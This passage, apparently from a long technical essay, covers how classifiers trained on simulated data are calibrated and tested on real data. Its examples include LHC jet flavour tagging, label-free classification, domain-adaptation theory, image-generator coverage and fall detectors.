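Suppose the physicists select 10,000 real jets, of which 90% are bottom jets, and the classifier tags 6,200. If it tags 2% of the other jets, the efficiency for bottom jets is (0.62 − 0.1 × 0.02)/0.9, or 68.7%. If the simulated efficiency is 70%, the scale factor is 0.981. A physicist whose simulation predicts 500 collisions with two tagged bottom jets would multiply 500 by 0.981 once for each jet and expect 481.

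The result depends heavily on the purity π. If only 88% of the selected jets were bottom jets, the same 6,200 tags would give an efficiency of 70.2% and a scale factor of 1.003, which is almost no correction. Physicists estimate the purity partly from simulation. In the ATLAS measurement, they also fit it to three sets of collisions chosen to contain more jets of other kinds, but the simulation of top pairs remains the largest source of systematic uncertainty. Greif notes that using a scale factor moves the uncertainty from the classifier's output to the scale factor, where it still has to be quantified.

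The other classes of jet need different calibration data. For jets with charm quarks, ATLAS physicists use top pairs in which one W boson decays into a charm quark and a strange quark. Light jets, which contain neither bottom nor charm quarks, are plentiful alongside Z bosons, but the classifier tags so few of them that bottom and charm jets far outnumber them in the tagged sample. The physicists therefore use a modified classifier that tags fewer bottom and charm jets and about the same share of light ones. They measure how often it tags light jets and extrapolate to the ordinary classifier, which adds a large uncertainty.

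*A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* reports that the corrections are usually below 5% for bottom jets, the class physicists are looking for, but can reach 20% for charm jets and 50% for light jets. The simulation is therefore least accurate for light jets, which are the most common source of false positives.

### GN2 in real collisions

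The ATLAS classifier GN2 is a good test of whether gains in simulation carry over to real data. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* compares GN2 with its predecessor, DL1d, on collisions recorded between 2015 and 2018. Both were trained on simulated jets. DL1d combines the outputs of more specialised algorithms, whereas GN2 takes the tracks of charged particles directly as input. These more detailed inputs give GN2 more opportunity to learn faults of the simulation, so it might lose some of its advantage on real jets.

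GN2 kept its advantage over DL1d on real data. With thresholds that keep 70% of bottom jets, its measured false-positive rate was lower than DL1d's by a factor of 3.5 for charm jets and 1.8 for light jets. In simulation, the factors were more than 3 and more than 1.6. Those figures are for a later run of the collider at slightly higher energy, so the small differences mean little. Part of the gain on charm jets came from the physicists' choice to give charm jets much more weight in GN2's combined score than in DL1d's. But GN2 also rejected more light jets, so it didn't simply trade one kind of error for another.

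The paper also found that simulation and data agreed about equally well for the two classifiers. Greif looks at a longer series of ATLAS classifiers and describes a gap in light-jet rejection that has grown as performance improved. The two accounts may be compatible, because if the percentage error stays the same, the absolute gap grows with the rejection.

The ATLAS physicists also ran GN2 on jets from other simulation programs. In one test they replaced Pythia with Herwig for the development of the jets, and in another they replaced all the programs before the detector simulation with Sherpa. GN2's tagging rates changed by no more than 2% for bottom jets, 4% for light jets and 10% for charm jets. These results are reassuring about the choice of program, but they would be a poor guide to the real error for light jets, where corrections to ATLAS classifiers can reach 50%. All the simulated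 collisions used the same detector simulation. Whether a light jet resembles a bottom jet depends partly on how precisely the detector measures tracks and how particles interact with its material, so a fault in the detector simulation would affect every version equally.

### Calibrating the whole score

A scale factor applies to one threshold. If physicists need a stricter threshold, or a different balance between bottom and charm jets, they have to measure a new scale factor. ATLAS physicists have measured corrections for up to five ranges of the score at once, but those corrections still don't allow an analysis to use the score as a continuous quantity.

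The calibration paper proposes correcting the scores themselves using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. With a single score per jet, this means sorting the simulated and real scores and matching them by rank. Suppose three simulated bottom jets have scores of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, and three real ones have 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The optimal map moves 0.60 to 0.55 and 0.80 to 0.70, and leaves 0.90 unchanged. The same number of simulated and real jets then pass any threshold.

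The ATLAS classifier gives three probabilities, for bottom, charm and light jets, and nobody can sort points in three dimensions. The physicists convert each probability p to its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and write q for the list of three. They then look for the map T that minimises

E_sim[‖T(q) − q‖²]

subject to the condition that T(q) has the same distribution in simulation as q has in real data. For this measure of distance there is only one such map, and it is the gradient of a convex function. The physicists therefore train a neural network whose structure guarantees convexity in q and take its gradient. The map also depends on the jet's transverse momentum, its momentum across the beam.

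This resembles the feature matching that failed when classes occurred at different rates, but here the real sample consists mostly of bottom jets, and the training leaves simulated jets of other kinds in place to account for the contamination. The map therefore matches bottom jets to bottom jets without relying on the classifier's predictions of what kind each real jet is.

The physicists applied the method to DL1r, a classifier older than DL1d. For jets with transverse momentum between 30 and 100 GeV, the average change in log-odds was at most 0.1, which would lower a probability of 70% to 68%. At the lowest and highest momenta, the average change reached 0.5 to 0.75, and a change of 0.75 would lower 70% to 52%. The average correction reduced the bottom-quark log-odds at every momentum, so the classifier gives real bottom jets lower bottom-quark scores, on average, than simulated ones.

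After the correction, simulated and real tagging rates agreed within the uncertainties at all four standard thresholds. They also agreed for a more complicated selection from a search for Higgs bosons that decay to charm quarks, even though the map wasn't fitted to that selection. One map can therefore replace many separate scale factors. But the comparisons used the same top-pair collisions that determined the map, so they don't test how well it works for bottom jets from other processes.

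A match between distributions also doesn't prove that the map moves each jet correctly, because many maps would produce the same match. The physicists prefer the map that makes the smallest change because the simulation contains decades of tested knowledge. This preference is sensible, but it is still an assumption. The method also has a practical drawback, because it takes the share of bottom jets from simulation, whereas the usual fits also constrain that share with real data.

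### A correct estimate for the wrong rule

Scale factors and transport maps change the simulated jets but not how the classifier treats real jets. If the classifier learned a poor rule from the simulation, calibration accurately measures its performance on real jets but doesn't improve it.

Suppose pump recordings contain two independent clues, a rattle and a whine. In the simulator, 90% of cracked pumps and 10% of intact ones rattle, while 60% of cracked pumps and 40% of intact ones whine. In the plant, the rates for the rattle and the whine are swapped, so the whine is the better clue. With equal numbers of cracked and intact pumps, the best rule in the simulator is to raise an alarm at a rattle and ignore the whine. Calibrating on real pumps would correctly estimate this rule's sensitivity at 60% and its false-positive rate at 40%, but a rule based on the whine would have achieved 90%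 and 10%.

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, take the existence of scale factors as a sign that classifiers trained on simulation are suboptimal on real data. This inference is plausible but doesn't strictly follow. If real cracks rattle more softly than simulated ones, sensitivity at a given threshold will be lower in the plant than in simulation, yet ranking pumps by loudness may still be the best possible rule. A scale factor of exactly 1 doesn't prove that a rule is good either, because the real data may contain clues that the classifier never learned to use.

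A wrong rule may also cause little loss. The top-quark classifiers of Furuichi and colleagues did no worse on Herwig jets when trained on Pythia instead of Herwig. In such cases, calibration fixes most of the problem, though two simulators may resemble each other more than either resembles reality.

### Classification without labels

A classifier has to train on real data to learn a better rule, and Metodiev and colleagues show that it can do so without labels. Their method requires two real samples that contain the same two classes in different proportions. A developer trains an ordinary classifier to tell the samples apart, then uses it unchanged to tell the classes apart.

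Let p_S and p_B be the distributions of the two classes, signal and background, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of signal in the two samples, with f₁ greater than f₂. The samples then have the distributions

p₁(x) = f₁ p_S(x) + (1 − f₁) p_B(x)

p₂(x) = f₂ p_S(x) + (1 − f₂) p_B(x)

The best way to separate two distributions is to rank each case by the ratio of their densities, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For the classes that ratio is L = p_S/p_B. For the samples, dividing top and bottom by p_B gives

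p₁/p₂ = (f₁ L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂ L + 1 − f₂)

The derivative of this expression with respect to L is (f₁ − f₂)/(f₂ L + 1 − f₂)², which is positive whenever f₁ is greater than f₂. The ratio for the samples therefore rises with L, so both ratios rank all cases in the same order. This means the best classifier for separating the two samples is also the best for separating the two classes, and the developer can train it without knowing f₁ or f₂.

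For example, suppose 80% of the pumps in an old plant and 20% of those in a newer one have cracks. A recording that is nine times as probable from a cracked pump as from a sound one is 2.8 times as probable in the old plant as in the new one. A recording that is nine times as probable from a sound pump is 0.35 times as probable in the old plant. The ratio between plants ranks recordings in the same order as the ratio between cracked and sound pumps, but it is closer to 1. It can never exceed f₁/f₂, which is 4 here, however clear the evidence of a crack.

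Because the contrast is weaker, the method needs more data, especially when one class is rare. If 0.2% of pumps in the first plant have cracks and 0.1% in the second, the recording with a ratio of 9 is only 1.008 times as probable in the first plant. The theorem still holds in the limit of unlimited data, but a classifier trained on any ordinary number of recordings would mostly learn noise.

Choosing a threshold does require some knowledge of the class shares. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each sample that the classifier flags, then

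P₁ = f₁ ε_S + (1 − f₁) ε_B and P₂ = f₂ ε_S + (1 − f₂) ε_B

where ε_S is the sensitivity and ε_B the false-positive rate. With shares of 80% and 20%, and with 66% and 24% of recordings flagged, the solution is a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. This is the confusion matrix method in reverse: the class frequencies are known and the error rates follow, with no need for a pure sample.

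In particle physics, the class proportions may have to come from a simulator. Metodiev and colleagues think this is acceptable for jets because the proportions depend mainly on the initial collision, which physicists understand much better than the fine structure of a jet. They also need the proportions only for a small test sample, so an error in them would affect the measured performance but not the ranking the classifier learned.

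### When a class looks different in the two samples

The proof assumes that each class has the same distribution in both samples. Otherwise the classifier can separate the samples by something unrelated to the classes. Suppose a hum from the building is present in 90% of recordings from the old plant and 10% of those from the new one. The hum is then nine times as common in the old plant's recordings, while even the surest sign of a crack is at most four times as common, so the classifier would mainly learn to tell the buildings apart.

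Metodiev and colleagues tested the method on jets that start from quarks and jets that start from gluons. The differences depend partly on low-energy particles far from the centre of the jet, which simulators may get wrong. On real data, physicists would use jets produced alongside a Z boson, which mostly come from quarks, and jets from two-jet collisions, which come from gluons more often. But even quark jets differ slightly between the two samples, because low-energy radiation links each jet to the rest of its collision.

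The experiment avoided this difficulty because the researchers simulated pure quark and gluon jets with Pythia and mixed them artificially, so the condition held by construction. They described each jet by five numbers, including its particle count, width and mass. They trained a small network to separate a mixture with 80% quark jets from one with 20%, and another network on correct labels. With 150,000 training jets each, the two networks told quark jets from gluon jets about equally well.

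Komiske, Metodiev and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Classify from Impure Samples with High-Dimensional Data*, then tested the condition itself. They simulated the two kinds of collision separately. Quark jets made up 88% of the jets produced alongside Z bosons and 37% of those in two-jet collisions. A larger network trained on 33-by-33-pixel images of these jets had an AUROC of 0.8626, compared with 0.8621 for a network trained on artificial mixtures with the same proportions. The difference is well within the variation between training runs, which is about 0.002.

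This is good evidence that the method works with complex inputs and tolerates the differences that Pythia produces between the two kinds of collision. But the test used only jets in a narrow range of momentum, which removed one obvious way of telling the samples apart. Pythia also generated both samples, so the test could not have detected whether real quark jets differ more between the two kinds of collision than Pythia's do. Neither experiment used real collisions, so neither shows that the method beats a classifier trained on simulation and then calibrated.

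Metodiev and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It handles only two classes. It also can't find a kind of particle that is absent from the data, which rules out many searches for new physics unless the new particle decays into familiar kinds of jet.

### When no pure sample exists

Calibration has a similar problem with new or very rare classes, because it needs real examples. CMS physicists had this problem with classifiers for heavy particles, such as fast-moving Higgs bosons, that decay into two bottom or two charm quarks within a single wide jet. A pure sample of such jets is hard to collect from real data, so the physicists use "proxy jets", which look similar but are easier to find (*Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions*, CMS Collaboration, 2025). Most proxy jets come from a gluon that splits into two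 bottom or two charm quarks.

Using a proxy assumes that the simulator is wrong about proxy jets by the same factor as about the jets of interest. CMS physicists try to make this more likely by using the same program to simulate how both kinds of jet develop. Newer classifiers make the assumption harder to satisfy because they are good at telling a heavy particle's decay from a gluon splitting, so fewer gluon jets resemble the jets of interest closely enough to serve as proxies.

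CMS physicists therefore calibrate on three samples: gluon jets that a further classifier selects as the most suitable, gluon jets that contain a muon, and real Z bosons that decay into two bottom quarks. The samples share few collisions, so each result is a check on the others, although the two methods based on gluon jets could share an error. The Z boson is probably the most convincing stand-in for a Higgs boson because it is also a heavy particle that decays into a pair of quarks.

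Greif describes an alternative that needs no pure sample. Physicists vary the classifier's inputs within their known uncertainties and record how much its output changes, which they can do even for a particle that nobody has observed. In a test on a conventional top-quark classifier, the uncertainty estimated this way was large enough to cover the measured scale factor at every momentum. All the scale factors were below 1, so the classifier was less sensitive on real jets than on simulated ones. Like domain randomization, the method includes only the errors that someone thought to vary.

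The same study found a trade-off between performance and robustness. One network was designed to give little weight to low-energy particles, whose behaviour physicists cannot calculate from first principles. With a threshold that kept half of the top jets, it let through one ordinary jet in 24. The strongest network used those particles and let through one in 156, but its performance was more uncertain. Much of its extra information came from the part of the simulation that physicists trust least, so a team without real data to calibrate on might reasonably prefer the weaker network.

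Even a pure sample can give a wrong estimate if its cases differ from those the classifier will be used on. Suppose the pump detector catches 95% of advanced cracks and 60% of early ones. If technicians mostly open pumps that already run badly, 80% of the cracks they find might be advanced, and they would measure a sensitivity of 88%. If only 30% of all cracks in the plant are advanced, the true sensitivity is about 70%. Measuring sensitivity separately for early and advanced cracks would solve this, provided someone can tell them apart and knows how common each is. Physicists similarly calculate scale factors for separate ranges of transverse momentum, but they usually average over a jet's other properties, so a correction measured on top pairs can still be wrong for bottom jets from another process.

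## Can a classifier be trusted on inputs the simulator never produced?

Training on simulated data can't guarantee that a classifier will cope with real inputs outside that data. Supporters of simulation expect it to if the training data is varied enough, as Tobin's network did with real tabletops. Theorists have worked out how badly such a classifier can perform and what a developer would have to know to rule out the worst performance.

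### A bound with one unmeasurable term

The classic result is the bound on target error that Zhao and colleagues restate. In its original form, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every classifier h in a chosen class satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + J

apart from a term for the limited number of samples. Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on source and target, and J is again the best combined error of any single classifier. The divergence d depends on pairs of classifiers. For each pair, one compares how often the two disagree on simulated inputs with how often they disagree on real ones, and d is twice the largest difference.

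Suppose the pump detector can only classify recordings by comparing their loudness to a threshold. Thresholds of 60 and 65 decibels give different results for exactly the recordings whose loudness is between those values. If 10% of the simulated recordings and 30% of the plant recordings are in that range, and no other range has a larger gap between the two percentages, then ½d is 0.2. The detector's error rate in the plant can then exceed its error rate in simulation by at most 20 percentage points plus J.

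To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves J. In the plant, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in the plant at most ½d more often than in the simulator, and in the simulator they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

A developer can estimate d by training a second classifier to separate the two domains, but cannot estimate J without labels for the real data. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) surveys later bounds and finds the same problem in those it studies closely. Without such labels, a developer can fully compute these bounds only by assuming both covariate shift and complete coverage.

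A more flexible class of classifiers can make J smaller, but it makes d larger. J is large if a single loudness threshold works well for neither the simulator nor the plant, whereas a flexible network may work well for both. But two flexible networks can disagree on almost any set of inputs, including one that contains most of the plant's recordings and none of the simulator's. If the two domains don't overlap, ½d can reach its maximum of 1, and the bound permits an error of 100%. The sample term is also large for flexible classes. With a million unlabelled inputs from each domain and a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of only 1,000, it is about 0.68.

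### Why unlabelled data cannot fill the gap

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that in general no algorithm can manage without knowing J. They consider three assumptions: that d is small, that J is small, and that covariate shift holds. Assuming that d and J are both small is enough for learning, but assuming covariate shift and only one of the other two is not, whatever the algorithm and however many unlabelled target cases it has.

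Their construction can be applied to the pump plant. Suppose the simulator's loudness readings always end in an odd thousandth of a decibel and the plant's always end in an even one, but the readings are otherwise distributed alike. In the simulator, pumps above 70 decibels have cracks and quieter pumps do not. Now imagine plant A, where the same rule holds, and plant B, where the rule is reversed. In either case, the developer sees the same labelled odd readings from the simulator and the same unlabelled even readings from the plant. Covariate shift holds for both plants, because no reading occurs in both the simulator and the plant, so no reading has conflicting labels.

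Any prediction a classifier makes for an even reading is right in one plant and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two plants add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. Density-ratio weighting doesn't solve this problem either. The same paper describes two tasks with identical training data where weighting removes nearly all the errors in one and makes nearly every answer wrong in the other.

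Nobody expects to find plant B, because we believe that similar recordings call for similar labels, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift. But Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. More encouragingly, they find that in some settings most of those cases can be unlabelled real ones.

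### Full coverage and partial coverage

Odunlami and colleagues assume covariate shift throughout and ask how the answer depends on coverage. When the simulator covers every real input and the density ratio is bounded, more simulated data reliably help, but the guaranteed improvement is slow. With n simulated cases, the bound on excess error has the form

excess error ≲ (a + c/√n)^½

where a measures how far the best available network is from the true posterior, and c depends mainly on the flexibility of the network. If a is zero, halving the bound takes 16 times as many cases. If the density ratio is unbounded but its average square is finite, halving it takes 256 times as many.

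These are upper limits, and actual training can go faster. In a small test, the researchers spread simulated points over a disk and placed the real ones on a ring inside it. Networks trained on the disk improved at about the same rate as networks trained on the ring. With small training sets, though, results from the disk-trained networks varied much more from run to run, since few simulated points might land on the ring. The researchers therefore recommend using many more simulated cases than the number of real cases that would be needed.

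A simulator can easily fail to cover every real input. Some image generators turn a fairly short list of random numbers into a picture, so their outputs form something like a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. A real image that lies off the sheet has probability zero under the generator. It is less clear whether this happens with diffusion models, which most current image generators use.

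With partial coverage, the real error has two parts:

real error = (1 − u) e_c + u e_u

A classifier's overall error rate on real inputs is (1 − u)e_c + u e_u, where u is the share of real inputs that the simulator never produces, e_c is the error rate on covered real inputs, and e_u is the error rate on uncovered ones. Simulated data contain no information about e_u. If e_c is 1% and u is 5%, the covered inputs contribute 0.95 × 1%, or 0.95%, and the uncovered ones contribute between 0% and 5%. The overall error rate is therefore between 0.95% and 5.95%.

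Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible class contains a classifier close to the upper end. It is almost ideal wherever the simulator produces data and gives the wrong answer almost everywhere else. Where the true label is uncertain, even the worst classifier is sometimes right, which lowers the upper end a little. No score computed from simulated data can distinguish this classifier from a good one, even with infinitely many cases. The theorem does not imply that training would select it, because that depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

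The 1% in this example is an error rate on real inputs. A simulated test set gives the same figure only if it contains the covered inputs in their real proportions. If some of these inputs are three times as common in reality as in the test set, the error rate on covered real inputs could be as high as 3%.

Even when the range for the total error is narrow, a detector can fail completely on a rare class. For example, 5,000 of 100,000 plant recordings might be uncovered, and those 5,000 might include all 100 recordings of cracked pumps. If the detector labels every uncovered recording as healthy, it misses every crack, but this adds only 100 errors to the 950 on covered recordings. The total error is then 1.05%, close to the lowest possible figure of 0.95%.

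### Small distances and smooth classifiers

When simulated and real inputs don't overlap at all, u is 100% and the error rate on real inputs could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This can happen even when the simulator comes very close to reality. People often measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move the simulated cases to turn their distribution into the real one.

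A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that a flexible classifier will be accurate on real data. In the example with odd and even readings, moving every simulated reading by a thousandth of a decibel produces plant A's distribution, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 decibels. A finer scale could make it as small as we like. But a classifier could use the last digit to apply the right rule to odd readings and the opposite rule to even ones. It would then make no errors in simulation and misclassify every pump in plant A.

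The guarantee returns if neither the classifier nor the truth can change abruptly. Let f(x) be the log-odds of a crack according to the classifier and f*(x) the true log-odds. Suppose that f changes by at most L_f per unit of distance and f* by at most L*. The predicted class flips only when f crosses zero, and the more probable true class flips only when f* does. Around a simulated input x, neither can happen within the radius

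r(x) = min( |f(x)|/L_f , |f*(x)|/L* )

If the classifier matches the ideal one at x, it must therefore match it everywhere inside that radius. Its excess error on real data is at most the share of real inputs outside all such neighbourhoods.

For example, suppose the classifier assigns log-odds of 4 to a simulated pump at 75 decibels, where the true log-odds are 3, and both can change by at most 2 per decibel. The radius is the smaller of 4/2 and 3/2, or 1.5 decibels, so the classifier gives the ideal answer for every recording between 73.5 and 76.5 decibels, whether the last digit is odd or even. Near 70 decibels the log-odds approach zero, so the guarantee covers smaller neighbourhoods around these borderline cases.

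Under similar conditions, Odunlami and colleagues also derive a bound in which the Wasserstein distance W does help:

excess error ≲ (a + c/√n + L·W)^½

L combines the limits on how fast the classifier and the true probability can change. A stricter limit on the classifier reduces the effect of W, but also makes the true posterior harder to fit, which raises a. In practice, the researchers recommend the version with neighbourhoods, because the derivation of this version is very pessimistic.

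A developer can enforce the limit on the classifier during training, but the limit on the true probability is an assumption about pumps. The result also depends on a suitable measure of distance. Loudness in decibels is a sensible measure for this plant. Two photographs of the same leopard, however, can differ in almost every pixel, so for images the neighbourhoods may contain few real inputs.

### A classifier built to fail

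Odunlami and colleagues tested how much of this matters for modern image generators. They took eight categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, with 1,300 photographs of each. A vision-language model captioned every photograph, and the generators used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each produced 10,400 images, one per caption. HunyuanImage 3.0 produced only 1,000 because it needed so much computation, bringing the total to 32,200. The captions keep the content of the generated images similar to that of the photographs, so the remaining differences come mostly from how the generators render it.

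A classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones was right almost every time, even though many of the generated images look like photographs. The researchers take this as a sign that the two distributions hardly overlap, but a finite test can't prove it.

They then built the bad classifier that the theorem predicts by training a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted ones. Its error rate was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. If the two kinds of image had overlapped much, the correct and inverted labels would have conflicted, and no network could have fitted both. In effect, this network could distinguish real images from generated ones and reverse its answer for the real ones.

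The researchers acknowledge that nobody would train a network this way by accident. To see what ordinary training does, they trained 90 networks from 14 architecture families on generated images alone. For each generator, networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in real error. Because the generators appear to cover almost none of the real images, the researchers attribute this relationship to how neural networks generalise. They say it remains an open question why the networks do so much better than the worst case.

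The correlation is good evidence that ordinary training does not produce anything like the constructed network. It is weaker evidence about how large the real error is. If every network's real error were ten times its error on generated images, the correlation would be perfect, but the networks might still be useless. The 90 networks also ranged from simple to elaborate designs with randomly chosen settings, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get.

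### What ordinary training does

Research on other kinds of shift has found similar results, with exceptions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for many models and datasets, including a simulated pose estimation task, but weaker ones for a tissue classification dataset and some artificial image corruptions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of how those studies selected models.

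Ordinary networks may avoid perverse behaviour because their predictions become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's output often drifts towards a constant, close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. Under cross-entropy, that prediction matches the class proportions in the training data. A pump detector trained on equal numbers of cracked and intact pumps would drift towards a 50% probability of a crack on unfamiliar recordings, while one trained on the plant's real mix would drift towards 0.1%. The second detector would raise no alarm on these recordings, which is sensible if most come from intact pumps, but it would miss new kinds of crack.

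Networks that perform equally well in simulation can also differ on real data. In another small test, Odunlami and colleagues drew simulated and real points from the same disk, with a straight boundary between the two classes, and then moved the simulated disk away. When it moved along the boundary, the median network still did much better than chance after the disks had separated. When it moved across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training data and the error rose steeply to chance. At one point during that rise, the best runs were still ideal on real data while the worst were already at chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same problem in practical systems, including medical imaging and genomics, where training can produce many models with equally strong test scores that behave very differently in use.

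Ordinary training also readily produces bad rules when they work in the simulator. A network trained on the DARPA traffic could have learned to recognise attacks by their time-to-live values even if no one had inverted a label. The image generators probably left similar traces on cats and bears, so those traces would not have helped a network tell the two apart. The encouraging correlation may therefore not extend to simulators whose artifacts appear in only one class.

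*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict real performance from unlabelled data, finds that these methods also fail on datasets where some irrelevant attribute is strongly correlated with the class. On groups of images without such a correlation, the five methods it tested ranked performance reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

Supporters of simulation can reasonably conclude that classifiers often work despite missing coverage, but not that a particular classifier does, because it could score well on simulated data and still fail on inputs the simulator missed. Supporters of adaptation are right that unlabelled data show which inputs the simulator missed, but matching the features of real and simulated inputs doesn't supply the missing labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that this matching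 can discard information needed for the label, perhaps more of it for real inputs than for simulated ones, and that nobody can observe the resulting error without real labels. The third view is the strongest on this question, though its supporters shouldn't treat the constructed classifier as a prediction of what will happen in practice.

### Measuring the uncovered error

A developer can estimate the missing quantity, e_u, by labelling some of the uncovered real inputs. Finding these inputs requires no labels. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) measures the coverage of generated images as the share of real images that have at least one generated image in their immediate neighbourhood, with distances measured in the features of a pretrained network. The real inputs without such a neighbour are the ones to label first. This method only approximates which inputs are uncovered, because the neighbourhoods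 depend on the features and the number of samples.

Suppose the plant's engineers identify the 5% of recordings that resemble nothing the simulator produced, open a random 200 of the pumps they came from, and find that the detector misclassified 30. The estimate of e_u is 15%, with a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points. If the error on covered recordings really is 1%, the total error is then between about 1.45% and 1.95%, compared with 0.95% to 5.95% before the inspection. A random sample of 200 pumps from the whole plant would have included only about ten of the uncovered kind.

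How much labels from the real (target) data help depends on the mismatch between simulated and real data. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) describes a continuum under covariate shift, from cases where target labels add little to cases where they greatly improve a classifier. It also presents a procedure that requests target labels only when they would help.

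If simulated and real inputs hardly overlap, as with the image generators, there is no covered part to rely on, and the engineers would have to label a random sample of all real inputs. With no errors in a sample of 300, they could be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But if there is one crack per 1,000 recordings, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no cracked pump, so it would mostly measure false alarms. If the simulator has only put cracks in the outer ring of the bearing, the engineers would have to test the detector on real pumps with inner-ring cracks to find out whether it catches them.

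## Can tests on simulated data stand in for tests on real data?

Inner-ring cracks are rare, so engineers might wait years to test the pump detector on enough of them, whereas a simulator could produce thousands of test recordings overnight. The results might support three different claims. The first is about the level of performance, for example that the detector will catch 90% of cracks in the plant. The second is about ranking, that this detector will do better in the plant than a rival. The third is about the probabilities the detector reports, for example that nine in ten pumps given a 90% probability of a crack have one.

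A simulated test can be right about one aspect of detector performance and wrong about another. If background noise in the plant lowers every detector's sensitivity by 20 points, their ranking stays the same but the simulated sensitivities are too high. If cracks are rarer in the plant than in the simulator, the simulated sensitivity can be right while the probabilities the detectors report are far too high.

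### Staged falls and real falls

Fall detectors are a good test of claims about performance level, because researchers have tried the same detectors on staged and real falls. Missed falls and false alarms are both serious. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) reports that half of the older people who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall die within six months. Alarm buttons often don't help. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which 80% of fallers did not or could not press theirs. But people will stop using a detector that raises too many false alarms.

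Bagalà's group ran 13 published fall detectors on recordings of real falls from a motion sensor worn at the lower back. The detectors are sets of rules, and a typical one raises an alarm if acceleration dips as the body drops, then peaks at impact, and the wearer is lying flat two seconds later. The developers had mostly chosen the thresholds using falls that healthy volunteers staged onto mats. In tests on staged falls, the detectors averaged 91% sensitivity and 99% specificity, according to Broadley and colleagues. In the test with 29 real falls, they averaged 57% sensitivity and 83% specificity.

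Two of the detectors distort these averages. Bagalà's group followed the developers' instructions and used the real falls to set these two detectors' thresholds, so both caught every fall but also flagged more than 80% of ordinary activity. The other 11 averaged about 49% sensitivity and about 95% specificity. The staged tests had therefore exaggerated sensitivity much more than specificity.

A specificity of 95% is still poor for a device that someone wears all day. The detector with the best balance had scored 100% on both measures with staged falls, but it caught 24 of the 29 real falls and raised 39 false alarms in 168 hours, about one every four hours. Its specificity was 97%, but that figure depends on how non-falls are counted. The researchers cut the recordings into one-minute windows and kept the 1,170 with enough movement. If they had kept all 10,050, the same 39 false alarms would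 have given a specificity of 99.6%. Broadley and colleagues recommend avoiding measures that depend on such a count. The number of false alarms per hour doesn't depend on it, although it does depend on how active the wearer is.

Many of the rules matched staged falls too closely. Some real fallers landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table, and never lay flat. Others fell onto a bed or sofa with a weak impact. Volunteers also know a fall is coming and the mat is soft, whereas someone who falls by accident usually tries to recover.

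However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging, because some of the loss in performance may come from testing on unusual patients. The researchers recorded 32 falls, then dropped three of them for technical reasons. Of the original 32, 30 came from nine people in studies of progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls.

### Better staging, and training on real falls

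Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, staged their falls more carefully, by showing ten young adults video clips of real falls in care homes and asking them to copy the most common kinds, including trips, slips and badly shifted weight. The volunteers also acted out near-falls, in which a person stumbles but recovers, because these produce high accelerations that could set off false alarms. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on 210 staged falls and 390 other movements. It detected 8 of 10 real falls by older people.

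Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, trained the same type of classifier on real falls instead. They had 143 falls from 40 people and 180 hours of other activity from 15 people. They tested the classifier only on people whose data was not used to train it. The table compares the three studies.

| Detector | Falls used to build it | Real falls caught | False alarms per hour |
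|---|---|---|---|
| Best balance in Bagalà and colleagues | Staged | 24 of 29 | 0.2 (168 hours) |
| Aziz and colleagues, care home residents | Staged copies of real falls | 1 of 1 | 0.05 (214 hours) |
| Aziz and colleagues, hospital patients | Staged copies of real falls | 7 of 9 | 0.15 (172 hours) |
| Palmerini and colleagues, usual threshold | Real | 116 of 143 | 0.56 (180 hours) |
| Palmerini and colleagues, strict threshold | Real | 77 of 143 | 0.06 (180 hours) |

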